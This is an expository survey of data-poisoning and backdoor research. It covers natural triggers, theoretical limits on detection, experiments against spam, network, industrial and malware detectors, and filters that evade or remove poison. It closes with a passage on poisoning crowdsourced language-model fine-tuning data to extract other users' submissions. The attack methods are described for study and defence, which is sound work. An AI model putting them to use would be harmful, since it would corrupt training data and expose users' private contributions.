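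Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone, since the pictures still showed cats. A model trained on the modified dataset tended to classify other things as cats when someone added a hat to the picture. Hats already occur in ImageNet, and a cat in a hat is unusual but not suspicious. An attacker could have contributed such pictures to a public collection without altering any existing ones. Khaddaj and colleagues ask whether a detector should be expected to flag them.

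They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet data answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, where adding antlers to pictures of other things makes models more likely to answer "deer".

Other researchers have found more of these natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports one that made an image classifier label every tested picture of a cat "bird", and similar ones in a language model, all without poisoning. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, July 2026) looked for them in the data, by searching ImageNet for visual patterns strongly linked to particular labels and using statistical controls to remove chance correlations.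 The remaining patterns changed models' predictions predictably, and in a more targeted way than ordinary image corruption does. They also worked on models with different architectures, which suggests that they come from the dataset rather than from one model.

*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* describes a way to search existing datasets for objects that often appear alongside the things a model classifies. These objects could serve as triggers, but someone would have to relabel the pictures first, whereas the tennis ball works on a model trained on the original labels.

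Natural backdoors make it harder to infer an attack from a model's behaviour. If a provider finds that a certain footer makes its spam filter accept any message, a spammer may have planted the footer, or it may have appeared in thousands of genuine messages and no spam. The provider probably wants to fix the weakness either way, but to decide whether to close somebody's account, it needs to know where the messages came from.

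### What defences have to assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sorted the existing defences against backdoors by their assumptions, and described how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design examples that don't separate |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | A hat is large but still looks ordinary |
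| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | Poisoned examples with correct labels can help |
| Features shared by more examples than the attacker can poison are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

The last failure follows from Feldman's theory. A defence can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples will have no effect by ignoring every feature that appears in only a few training examples, but the model then fails to learn much of the long tail of rare genuine examples.

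Khaddaj and colleagues proposed another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training data. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because it has no effect on the output when there are none and determines the output when there are enough. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to look for the attacker's trigger first.

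To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models for each attack on random parts of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the prediction for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's labels, and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups, or 20% in one case. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger had ranged from 11% to 76%, and the removal raised it to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points in most cases.

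The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. A random half of the dataset still contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller parts of the data solved the problem.

The method also has a high false positive rate by design. When the attacker poisoned 1.5% of the 50,000 training images, the defence removed 5,000 images, of which at least 4,250 were genuine. It would still remove 10% of a clean dataset, because every dataset has a strongest feature. Losing genuine images doesn't matter much for CIFAR-10, where the classes are large, but it could matter for the gardening society.

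Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim about indistinguishability with examples, but Pichler and colleagues proved a related theorem about detectors that must decide whether a training set contains poison. The detector has the whole set and knows the exact distribution of genuine data, but doesn't know what the attacker's examples look like. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of genuine data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

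This holds even if the two distributions barely overlap. Suppose all possible images are equally likely to be genuine, and the attacker secretly picks a thousandth of them and draws every poisoned example from that selection. TV is then 0.999, so someone who knew the selection could sort the images almost perfectly. No one else could tell poisoned images from genuine ones until images started to repeat.

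If the number of possible examples is finite, detection becomes possible once the dataset is large enough. Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum dataset size for an error rate of 10%. The minimum is about ten examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, but at least 10^3697 for images in CIFAR-10's format.

They conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attacker, but that detection can still work in specific cases. Their theorem covers attacks that no model would learn anything from, such as the secret selection above, so it is too pessimistic about attacks that have to be effective. But they also built an effective attack against a statistical test when the attacker knew how the test worked. The test measured the data along a single direction, and the attacker moved the examples without changing their distribution along that direction. The test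 did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24), even though half of the 150 training examples were poisoned.

A provider can't avoid the problem by training a robust model instead of filtering. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that filtering out enough backdoored examples and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems, meaning that a solution to one gives a solution to the other with about the same amount of data.

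### Knowing that a dataset was poisoned, without knowing where

It can be much easier to detect that somebody poisoned a dataset than to find the poisoned examples. Suppose 1% of the provider's mail is normally about gardening. A million messages should then include about 10,000 gardening messages, give or take a few hundred. A spammer adds 1,000 messages that follow exactly the same distribution as genuine gardening mail. The new total of about 11,000 is far too high to be chance, so the provider can be practically certain that something has changed. Yet each gardening message has a one in eleven chance of being the spammer's, and no analysis of the text can improve that estimate.

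More data helps only with the first task. Pichler and colleagues proved that when a fraction γ of N examples is poisoned, the average of a detector's two error rates is at least

½ − ½ γN × TV

Here TV is the distance between clean and poisoned examples. If TV is 0.1 and 1% of the data is poisoned, a detector with 100 examples is wrong at least 45% of the time, so at best it is barely better than chance. With 1,000 examples, the formula no longer sets a minimum error rate. The limit for judging a single message, 1 − TV, does not depend on how many other messages the provider has.

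A provider that knows only that something has changed can still go back to an older copy of the data, or discard everything that arrived that week. Either step would also lose genuine mail, and the change might have a harmless cause, such as the start of spring.

The most optimistic result in this area relies on such a comparison with older data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any attack that succeeds, by the paper's definition, leaves a statistical trace that a fairly fast test can find, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

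The test needs one dataset known to be clean and another that may be poisoned. The provider trains a model on each and gives both models the same input. For each possible label, the test calculates how strange the combination of input and label is compared with the reference data. It rules out a label if fewer than, say, 5% of the reference examples are at least as strange. This leaves a set of plausible labels for each model, and the test flags the input if the two sets have no label in common.

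If both datasets are clean and independent of each other, the label set from each contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. Both sets therefore contain it at least 90.25% of the time, so they fail to overlap at most 9.75% of the time. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input with the trigger if the label set from the clean data excludes the attacker's label and the one from the poisoned data excludes every other label. The two sets then can't overlap, so the test flags the input.

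Much of the theorem's strength comes from this definition. An attack counts as effective only if it produces a confident disagreement with a model trained on clean data, and the test checks for that disagreement. The result is still useful because an attacker can't avoid the test without weakening the attack.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, at poisoning levels where the attack nearly always worked, the test missed 1.2% to 2.4% of images with the trigger and wrongly flagged 0.8% to 1.6% of clean ones. It also caught most cases of a subtler attack that changed how the model classified one particular image. These error rates are low, but in a dataset of a million examples, 250 of them malicious, a false positive rate of 0.8% would still mean wrongly flagging about 8,000 clean examples.

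Khaddaj and colleagues say that nobody can recognise a backdoor from the dataset alone without making assumptions. The theorem of Esfandiari and colleagues assumes that the source was once clean and that the provider kept data from that time, so the two results conflict less than they may seem to. In the tennis ball example, models trained on the old and new data would both answer "tennis ball", so the test would give no reason to flag the picture. If an attacker had added the cats in hats after the old data was collected, only the newer model would mistake a dog in a hat for a cat, and the test could detect the change.

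But the same change could happen without an attacker. If people started dressing up their cats and posting the photographs, the newer model would learn the same association. The test can show that a model's behaviour has changed since the clean data was collected, but not that anyone intended it. The theorem also assumes that the clean examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Mail that changes with the seasons doesn't meet this condition.

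The test needs clean data to start from, which is a serious restriction for an uncurated dataset, particularly if engineers follow Microsoft's advice to assume their data is already poisoned. Esfandiari and colleagues say they don't know how much clean data the test requires, or whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any. The provider also has to test the right inputs. In the experiments, the researchers had images with the trigger, but a provider that has never seen the trigger would have to wait for it to turn up.

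There is a further gap for poisoning by contribution, because Esfandiari and colleagues define an attack as a change to some of the examples already in a dataset. They acknowledge that this leaves out attacks that add examples to create a false association. They think their method can detect such attacks, but they leave to future work the definition of success that a proof would need. They concentrate on altered examples partly because a dataset that suddenly grew would attract attention. That may be true of a fixed collection, but the email provider's dataset grows every night.

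## Experiments: systems that keep retraining on new data

An attacker who contributes a share v of the new data can move an averaging detector only up to the limit v/(1 − v), according to a proof about idealised data. Kloft and Laskov also tested this limit on real web traffic. They took 2,950 normal requests from the web server of a German research institute and generated 69 attacks of 20 kinds with Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They set the detector's radius to reject 0.1% of normal requests.

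In one test the attacker supplied all the new data but had to build real strings of bytes, which could only approximate the ideal attack points. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack requests, at about half the theoretical speed. All 20 kinds of attack succeeded, and none required replacing more than 35% of the stored data.

Another test mixed the attacker's requests with genuine ones. The attack that Kloft and Laskov simulated lay 0.179 radii beyond the boundary, so the formula predicts that the attacker must supply 15.2% of the requests for it to succeed. The attack succeeded at 16%, but at 14% it stalled, even after enough new requests to fill the detector's window several times.

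For the 20 kinds of attack, the predicted share of requests that an attacker would have to send ranges from 5.5% to 15.2%. Most of these figures were calculated from measured distances, not found by simulating attacks. To reach 5.5%, an attacker would have to send about 58,000 requests a day to a site that gets a million genuine ones, but only 12 to a site that gets 200.

### A spam filter poisoned in one step

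In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues needed a much smaller share to damage SpamBayes, the filter that scores messages by their words. They trained it on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. The attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and the victim always correctly labelled the attacker's messages as spam.

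Each attack message contained a huge vocabulary, such as the 90,000 most common words in a collection of internet discussion posts. The researchers added 101 of these messages, 1% of the training set, and retrained the filter once. It then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

So few messages were enough because the scores of rare words are easy to shift. If a word occurs in 20 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, 101 attack messages raise its score from 0 to 83%, ignoring smoothing. Mail with unusual vocabulary, such as the Welsh gardening newsletter, would therefore probably be the first to be wrongly marked as spam.

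The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were so long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when the messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A provider that measured the poisoned share in words would have noticed the attack immediately.

They also tried a targeted version, which needs far fewer words. In their example, a contractor wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid, so he sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use. The researchers added 300 such messages to 5,000 ordinary ones (6%, although the paper gives 16%) and repeated the test for 20 target emails. An attacker who guessed 30% of a target email's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

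The researchers' main defence measured how much each message harmed the filter. They trained a small spam filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect one, and compared the two versions on 50 others. Each dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4. The test caught every dictionary message without a false positive, although the researchers tried it on only 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the targeted messages, because they make the filter misclassify an email that hasn't arrived yet.

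### Slow and sudden poisoning of network traffic

Nelson and colleagues poisoned their spam filter all at once. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compared sudden and gradual attacks on a detector of unusual traffic on a large computer network.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It treats those patterns as normal and raises an alarm if too much of the traffic doesn't fit them. The attacker plans to flood one route through the network with traffic. Beforehand, the attacker poisons the training data only by adding to it, sending junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route so that the traffic there varies more. When the operator retrains the detector, PCA treats more of this variation as normal.

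The group used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites, measured every five minutes. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Attackers did better if they could see how much traffic was entering the network and add more extra traffic when the network was already busy.

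In the gradual version, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more with each retraining. Each round makes the detector more tolerant of the next. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, by the same group, the gradual attack needed much less chaff than the sudden one and took only moderately longer. The researchers called it a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) used the same image for attacks on systems that estimate distances between computers on a network.

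This agrees with the theory of the averaging detector, in which an attacker with more rounds of retraining needs fewer messages. A limit on sudden changes in traffic would therefore be a weak defence on its own, since a patient attacker can stay below it.

### A model that labels its own data

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few examples and collects many more without labels, often from the internet. The model learns from the labelled examples, guesses labels for the others, and then trains on those guesses as well. One method, UDA, treats a guess as a label once the model gives it a probability of at least 95%.

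Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed how an attacker can poison a model by uploading pictures without any labels. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a dog as a bird. The attacker uploads that picture along with a series of intermediate pictures that change step by step from one the developer has labelled "bird" into the dog.

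The first picture in the chain is nearly identical to the labelled bird, so the model soon classifies it as a bird with high confidence and starts training on that prediction. This makes the model more confident that the next picture is a bird, and so on along the chain. In one run with ten classes, the model initially gave every picture in the chain a 10% probability of belonging to the attacker's class. It had learned the labelled picture after ten passes through the data, and the label reached the target after about 80.

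This is probably the most direct experimental support for Microsoft's claim that low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data. The poisoned pictures start without labels, and the training algorithm ends up treating them much as if a person had labelled them. Their number matters, but they also have to form a path to the target. When Carlini placed too few pictures near the target, the label typically spread about nine tenths of the way and stopped.

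Carlini tested the attack on three image collections and three leading training methods. It succeeded in 67% of attempts on average when 0.1% of the pictures were poisoned, or about 50 in a collection of 50,000, and in 91% when 0.5% were poisoned. The model's overall accuracy stayed the same.

Carlini made only eight attempts for each combination of collection, method and share, because a single training run could take from 20 hours to more than five days of computing. In a larger test of 1,600 shorter runs, the success rate fell to 51%. It was 85% for some target labels, such as "bird", but only 25% for "horse". Carlini couldn't explain why some pictures were much harder to poison than others.

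The basic attack requires the attacker to know one of the developer's labelled examples. Attackers who knew none and poisoned 1% of the data got the label they wanted in roughly half of attempts, though the model always mislabelled the target in some way. The simplest chains used blends of two pictures, which a person could easily recognise as odd. Carlini therefore also used an image generator to make more natural intermediate pictures, and the attack worked in nine of ten trials with 1% of the data poisoned.

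More accurate training methods were easier to poison. In one comparison, the attack succeeded in over 80% of attempts on the three leading methods but rarely worked on four older methods with an accuracy of about 60%. When Carlini deliberately trained the leading methods less well, the attack succeeded less often on them too. A likely reason is that a method that learns more from unlabelled data also learns more from the attacker's part of it.

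More labelled examples made the attack less successful in some cases. When Carlini increased the number of labelled examples from 40 to 4,000 on one collection, the share of attacks that succeeded against a method called MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight. Against FixMatch, the most accurate method, it stayed at seven in eight.

### Watching which predictions change together

Carlini's main defence tracks how the model's predictions change during training. A genuine unlabelled picture usually resembles many others, each of which influences its label a little, while the pictures in the attacker's chain mostly influence one another.

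To measure this, the defence records the model's predictions for every unlabelled picture after each pass through the data. Let Δᵢ(u) be the change in the predictions for picture u between pass i and pass i + 1. If u influences another picture v, then v's predictions should change in a similar way one pass later. The defence therefore computes, in essence,

Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ(u) − Δᵢ₊₁(v)‖²

A small sum suggests a strong influence. For each picture, the defence averages the sums for the five pictures most closely linked to it and removes the picture if the average is very low.

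In a typical run, genuine pictures averaged about 0.02, and every poisoned picture was below 0.0002. The defence separated the two groups perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defence still found every poisoned picture but also flagged 0.1% of genuine ones. It roughly doubles the training time, because the developer must train once to find the poisoned pictures and again without them.

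The genuine pictures that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, not anomalies. Losing a few duplicates doesn't harm a model much. But all three collections contain a small number of large classes, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare kinds of data. For example, a dozen issues of a gardening newsletter might resemble one another and little else, and their labels could then change together as those of the attacker's examples do. Carlini also expected future attacks to defeat the defence.

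### Industrial detectors that seemed hard to poison

Some detectors were harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison a detector for a water-treatment plant and failed to hide any of ten attacks at full strength.

The data came from a scaled-down plant in Singapore, which recorded the state of its sensors and pumps every second through seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. In one attack, a water-level sensor falsely indicates that a tank is nearly empty, so the control system keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the actual readings, since a large difference suggests that the readings don't follow the patterns the network has learned.

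The attacker controlled a sensor and knew everything about the detector. This is more access than a contributor normally has, but the attacker couldn't edit stored data. The detector retrained only on readings that hadn't raised an alarm, so the attacker had to feed it false readings that gradually approached the planned attack. The poisoned detector also had to keep accepting normal readings, because a surge of false alarms would expose the attacker.

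Kravchik and Shabtai then weakened the attacks and hid four of the ten. For three of these, they could prevent the poisoning by giving the detector readings from two more related sensors. For the fourth, they halved the difference between readings and reconstruction that would trigger an alarm.

The researchers suggested two reasons for the detector's resistance. Physical laws tie the readings together, so a false water level also has to fit the flow into the tank and the state of the pumps. The network also had few parameters, so it was hard to change its response to the attack without changing its response to normal readings. The size of an attack also affected how hard it was to hide. One false water level reached 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. With simpler artificial signals, they could hide only moderate attacks, and the largest of these took more poisoned data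 than there was genuine training data.

Later work by the same lead author largely reversed the finding. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, December 2020) reported that the attacks did work on real plant data. A longer study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), tried seven attacks on the same water plant against four versions of the detector, which looked at stretches of data of different lengths. The simpler of its two poisoning methods hid six of the attacks from all four versions and the seventh from the version that looked at the shortest stretches.

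The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The researchers didn't know the true sensor readings during the original attacks, so for the 2022 study they recreated the attacks by altering normal data. They also changed the detector's final layer and training method. Some of the difference in results may come from these changes, but the 2020 result is no longer good evidence that physical data protects a detector.

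The 2022 study also tested a simulated chemical plant, which is more realistic than a recording of a water plant in that its controllers react to false readings. Those reactions could set off the alarm or shut the plant down too early, so the researchers had to train extra models to predict them. All four attacks they tried then succeeded, using between 4 and 11 poisoned stretches of data. In three of the attacks the poisoned detector raised no alarms, and in the fourth it raised them only just before the shutdown.

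However, when Kravchik and colleagues prepared the poison for one kind of neural network and the defender used another, the attack failed in all 70 settings they tested. Many attacks on artificial signals also required several times as much poisoned data as genuine training data. With unlimited time, the attacker could get almost any attack on these signals accepted, but the researchers thought this would rarely be practical because normal changes in the plant would undo the poisoning and a person might notice it.

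Running two detectors at once made poisoning harder. One checked short stretches of data and the other checked longer ones, and either could raise an alarm. For one attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool the first detector alone, 5 to fool the second alone, and 62 to fool both.

### Malware detectors and wrong labels

Security firms retrain their malware detectors continually because new malware appears every day. In May 2026, *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, by Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, tested what happens when an attacker submits altered malware to such a system.

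The experiments used 12,500 Windows programs. The attacker added pieces of harmless programs to malicious ones without changing what the malicious ones did. Some additions went into the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, and others were whole sections of a file. The attacker knew roughly which features of a file the defender's detector examined, but had no access to the detector or its private training data, so used a separate detector as a stand-in.

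Before the poisoning, the defender's detector caught 94.7% of malicious programs (its recall). The researchers then added the altered files to its training data with the label "harmless" and retrained it once.

| Additions to each malicious file | Malicious files that the stand-in detector stopped recognising | Poisoned share | Recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the import table | 2.9% | 2.85% | 86.0% |
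| 2 sections | 39.0% | 5.81% | 93.4% |
| 2 to the import table and 2 sections | 34.5% | 5.24% | 93.5% |
| 5 to the import table and 5 sections | 47.4% | 6.68% | 93.0% |
| 8 to the import table and 8 sections | 50.8% | 6.73% | 93.1% |

The smallest change to the files did the most damage, even though the share of poisoned files was also the smallest. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between malicious and harmless programs. A heavily altered file may only affect how the detector classifies other heavily altered files.

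The damage depended on the wrong labels, because the detector's performance stayed stable when the researchers added the same files with the label "malicious". An attacker who can submit files but not label them would therefore have to fool the person or system that assigns the labels. The researchers assumed the wrong labels and didn't measure how often a real labelling process would make this mistake. The additions to the import table that did the most damage were also the worst at fooling the stand-in detector, which changed its verdict on only 2.9% of the malicious files.

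The fall in recall also overstates how much worse the detector had become at telling malicious files from harmless ones. Its false positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9% at the same time, because the score a file needed to count as malicious had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. A measure of how well the detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones, regardless of the cut-off, stayed at 0.992. The poisoning had mostly raised the cut-off, so a defender with a trusted reference set could probably recover much of the lost recall by lowering it.

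Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that examines files before they enter the training data. It uses three models, based on a file's byte distribution, its text and libraries, and its structure. A file gets through only if all three agree on it. The filter kept 84.5% of clean data and removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. The structural model alone would have removed 94.2% of those files.

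If 1,000 of 100,000 incoming files were poisoned, a filter with these rates would reduce the poisoned share from 1% to about 0.05%. It would also remove about 15,300 genuine files and 956 poisoned ones, so only about 6% of the removed files would be malicious.

The 95.6% figure applies to files with eight additions of each type, which did far less damage than the lightly altered files. The researchers say the structural model also readily detects additions to the import table, but an attacker who made subtler changes might do better. They tested only one round of poisoning and left repeated attacks to future work, so the study doesn't show whether an attacker could weaken the filter over many rounds of retraining.

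## Experiments: filters that search a dataset for poisoned examples

The malware filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested examined each file as it arrived. Many other filters run on a complete dataset just before training, so they can compare each example with all the others. To judge such a filter, a developer needs to know how much of the genuine data it removes as well as how much of the poison, because a filter that deleted the whole dataset would remove all the poison.

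### How the main filters work

Suppose the email provider represents every message by its word counts, and computes one average for the messages labelled spam and another for those labelled legitimate. A simple filter gives a message x with label y the score

s(x, y) = ‖x − m(y)‖

where m(y) is the average of the messages with that label. It then removes the highest-scoring messages, for example the top 5% of each class. This is much like the averaging detector, with a separate ball for each label. The Welsh gardening newsletter shares few words with the average legitimate message, so it would get a high score. A variant measures distance only along the line that joins the two averages. The newsletter might survive that version, if its unusual words have nothing to do with spam.

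Other filters compare a message with its nearest neighbours instead of an average. Some remove a message if its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. Others remove a message labelled "legitimate" if most of its nearest neighbours are labelled "spam", which can catch a message that looks ordinary but has the wrong label. A filter can also train a model on the whole dataset, including the poison, and then remove the examples that the model fits worst.

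A filter can examine a neural network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from an input. Inputs that the network treats alike get similar lists. Poisoned examples may stand out there even if they look ordinary, because the network relies on the trigger to label them, not on the rest of their content. Activation clustering divides the representations in each class into two groups and removes the examples in the smaller group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it.

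A short calculation shows when the spectral method can work. Suppose a fraction p of a class is poison, and that the poison lies a distance d from the genuine examples in some direction. This adds

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance in that direction. If the genuine examples have a variance of 1 and d is 10, a poisoned share of 5% adds 4.75, which is hard to miss. A share of 0.5% adds only about 0.5, which the natural differences between directions could easily hide. A rare genuine group of the same size, at the same distance, adds exactly as much as the poison.

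The "reject on negative impact" test caught every dictionary message sent to SpamBayes. It measures an example's harm by comparing models trained with and without it, so a provider with a million new messages would have to train at least a million extra models.

Finally, a filter can measure each example's distance to a trusted reference set, so that poisoned examples can't shift the average or count as each other's neighbours. Every filter, including these, has to rely on some assumption about how poisoned examples differ from genuine ones.

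### Filters against poison that doesn't hide

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, 2018) wanted a filter that was faster than retraining a model for every example. Their filter computed how unusual each example in a trusted reference set was within its own class. They then set the cut-off so that 90%, 95% or 99% of genuine examples should pass.

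They tested this on spam and on pictures of handwritten ones and sevens. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and calculated which added examples would do the most damage, but did not account for any filter. Adding 40 poisoned emails to 200 genuine ones raised the spam filter's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. After filtering, the error rate was between 11.1% and 13.7%, depending on the distance measure and the cut-off. On the digits, the attack raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best filters reduced it to about 7%. Filtering did little harm when there was no poison; in the worst case, it raised the error rate on digits from 3.7% to 4.9%.

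The study reports error rates, not the share of poisoned examples removed. The cut-offs imply that its filters removed between 1% and 10% of the genuine data. The filters worked well because the most damaging examples lay far from any genuine ones.

The filters worked less well against a cruder attack that only changed the labels of randomly chosen emails. That attack raised the error rate to 18.0%, and filtering lowered it only to 14.9%. Against the optimised poison, the same filter with the same cut-off had lowered the error rate to 11.6%. The cruder attack did less damage than the optimised one without filtering but more with it, because its examples looked more like genuine mail.

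The trusted reference sets were also as large as the training sets, with 200 emails and 800 digits. A provider with that many trusted examples could train on them and ignore the rest.

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested a defense that needed no trusted data. The experiment used 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken words. The attacker took about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words, added a quiet clap to each, and changed their labels to "left". A model trained on the resulting dataset classified practically any miscellaneous word with a clap as "left". A contributor couldn't alter existing recordings, but could submit new ones similar to the altered ones.

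Their filter first trains a network on the recordings without using the labels, so that wrong labels can't affect the representations it learns. It sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters and discards every recording whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. It then uses the remaining data to find a representation that separates the classes better, and repeats the clustering. This removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the genuine ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. By these figures, a little over half of the discarded recordings were poisoned.

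The older methods did badly in the same test. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison but also 43% of the genuine data. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the genuine data, which is worse than deleting recordings at random. The size of the attack may explain this. The poison outnumbered the 3,577 genuine recordings in the class "left", so a method that removes the smaller group in a class would tend to remove the genuine recordings.

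Thebaud and colleagues tried ten variations of the attack, with different words, sounds and volumes. In nine of them, the filter removed between 97.6% and 100% of the poison and between 5.3% and 8.0% of the genuine data. When the trigger was music, the filter missed only 1.4% of the poison, or about 75 recordings, but the attack still worked 21% of the time.

In the tenth variation, the clap was at half volume instead of one-tenth volume. The filter removed 0.02% of the poison, apparently a single recording, and 5.8% of the genuine data. A likely explanation is that the loud clap dominated the representations, so the poisoned recordings formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. A person listening to the recordings would probably have noticed this attack before the others. Nobody in the study designed an attack to evade the filter, but an attacker who knew how it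 worked could have done so just by making the clap louder.

The researchers could reduce the loss of genuine data to about 0.3% in most cases by assuming that the attacker had targeted one class and removing recordings only from the most suspicious class. In one test, the method apparently picked the wrong class. The poison stayed in the dataset, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

### Poison that passes the filters

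In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave their attacker the harder task of damaging the model as much as possible using only examples that common filters would keep.

The experiments tested five filters, each using a different measure of how unusual an example was: its distance from its class average, that distance measured only along the line between the class averages, its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, how badly a model fitted it, and how much of it the dataset's main patterns left unexplained. Each filter removed 5% of every class. The attacker could only add examples to the dataset, but chose both their content and their labels. The added examples equalled 3% of the genuine data, or about 124 messages for a spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails.

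The error rate rose from 3% to 24% for the spam filter, and from 12% to 29% for a model that sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker prepared one set of poisoned examples for all five filters, and these error rates are for whichever of the five worked best. The same filters had defeated every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which was designed with filters in mind.

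The new attacks worked for two main reasons. An attacker can easily evade filters that look for isolated examples by submitting several nearly identical ones, since none of them is then isolated. Filters based on class averages are harder to influence, because 3% of the data barely changes an average. But that also makes them predictable, so the attacker can work out which examples will pass and choose the most harmful. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers with two classes and a fixed filter of this kind, an attacker can do just as much harm with many copies of only two distinct examples, one for each class, as with a more varied set.

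Removing the examples that a model fits badly didn't solve the problem either. The attacker aimed for a model that would fit the poison well and the genuine test data badly, so the poisoned examples didn't stand out as errors.

Koh and colleagues report error rates but not how much poison each filter caught. Each filter removed a fixed 5% of the data, so one that caught no poison would have removed about 210 genuine Enron emails.

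This attacker knew a lot, including the filters, the genuine training data and the test emails. Knowing less weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Without the test emails, the strongest version of the attack caused a 19.0% error rate instead of 23.7%. If the defender trained the model differently than the attacker expected, the filter that removes badly fitted examples reduced the damage significantly, but the other four did not.

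The attacks were also less effective on two image datasets, for which earlier research had proved limits on the damage an attacker could do if the defender filtered by class averages. All the models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than modern neural networks. The results show that a filter's success against an attacker who ignores it is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who accounts for it, but they don't show that every filter fails on every dataset.

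### Filtering text that users contribute

Companies often fine-tune language models on conversations that users have submitted. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who contributes to such a dataset to learn what other people have contributed. In each poisoned example, the prompt is a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the response is a suitable question. A model trained on these examples becomes more likely to answer similar requests with questions from its training data. In one case, adding 50 poisoned examples let the attacker recover 8.8% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

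Such examples contain nothing false or offensive, so a filter has little evidence to use. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of them with 5,040 genuine mathematics examples. They ran each of three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses, and on both together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example, which made ten settings in all. They set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data, about the true poisoned share, an advantage that a real provider would lack.

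They scored the filters by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall R (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. The best score was 0.378, from a detector called CVDD that examined only the responses. Its precision was 36.9% and its recall 38.8%, so it caught about 38 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 65 genuine ones, or 1.3% of the genuine data. The next best score was 0.139. The language model caught about four poisoned examples and wrongly flagged roughly 230 genuine ones. Five of the ten settings caught no poison, although the paper's text says "most" did.

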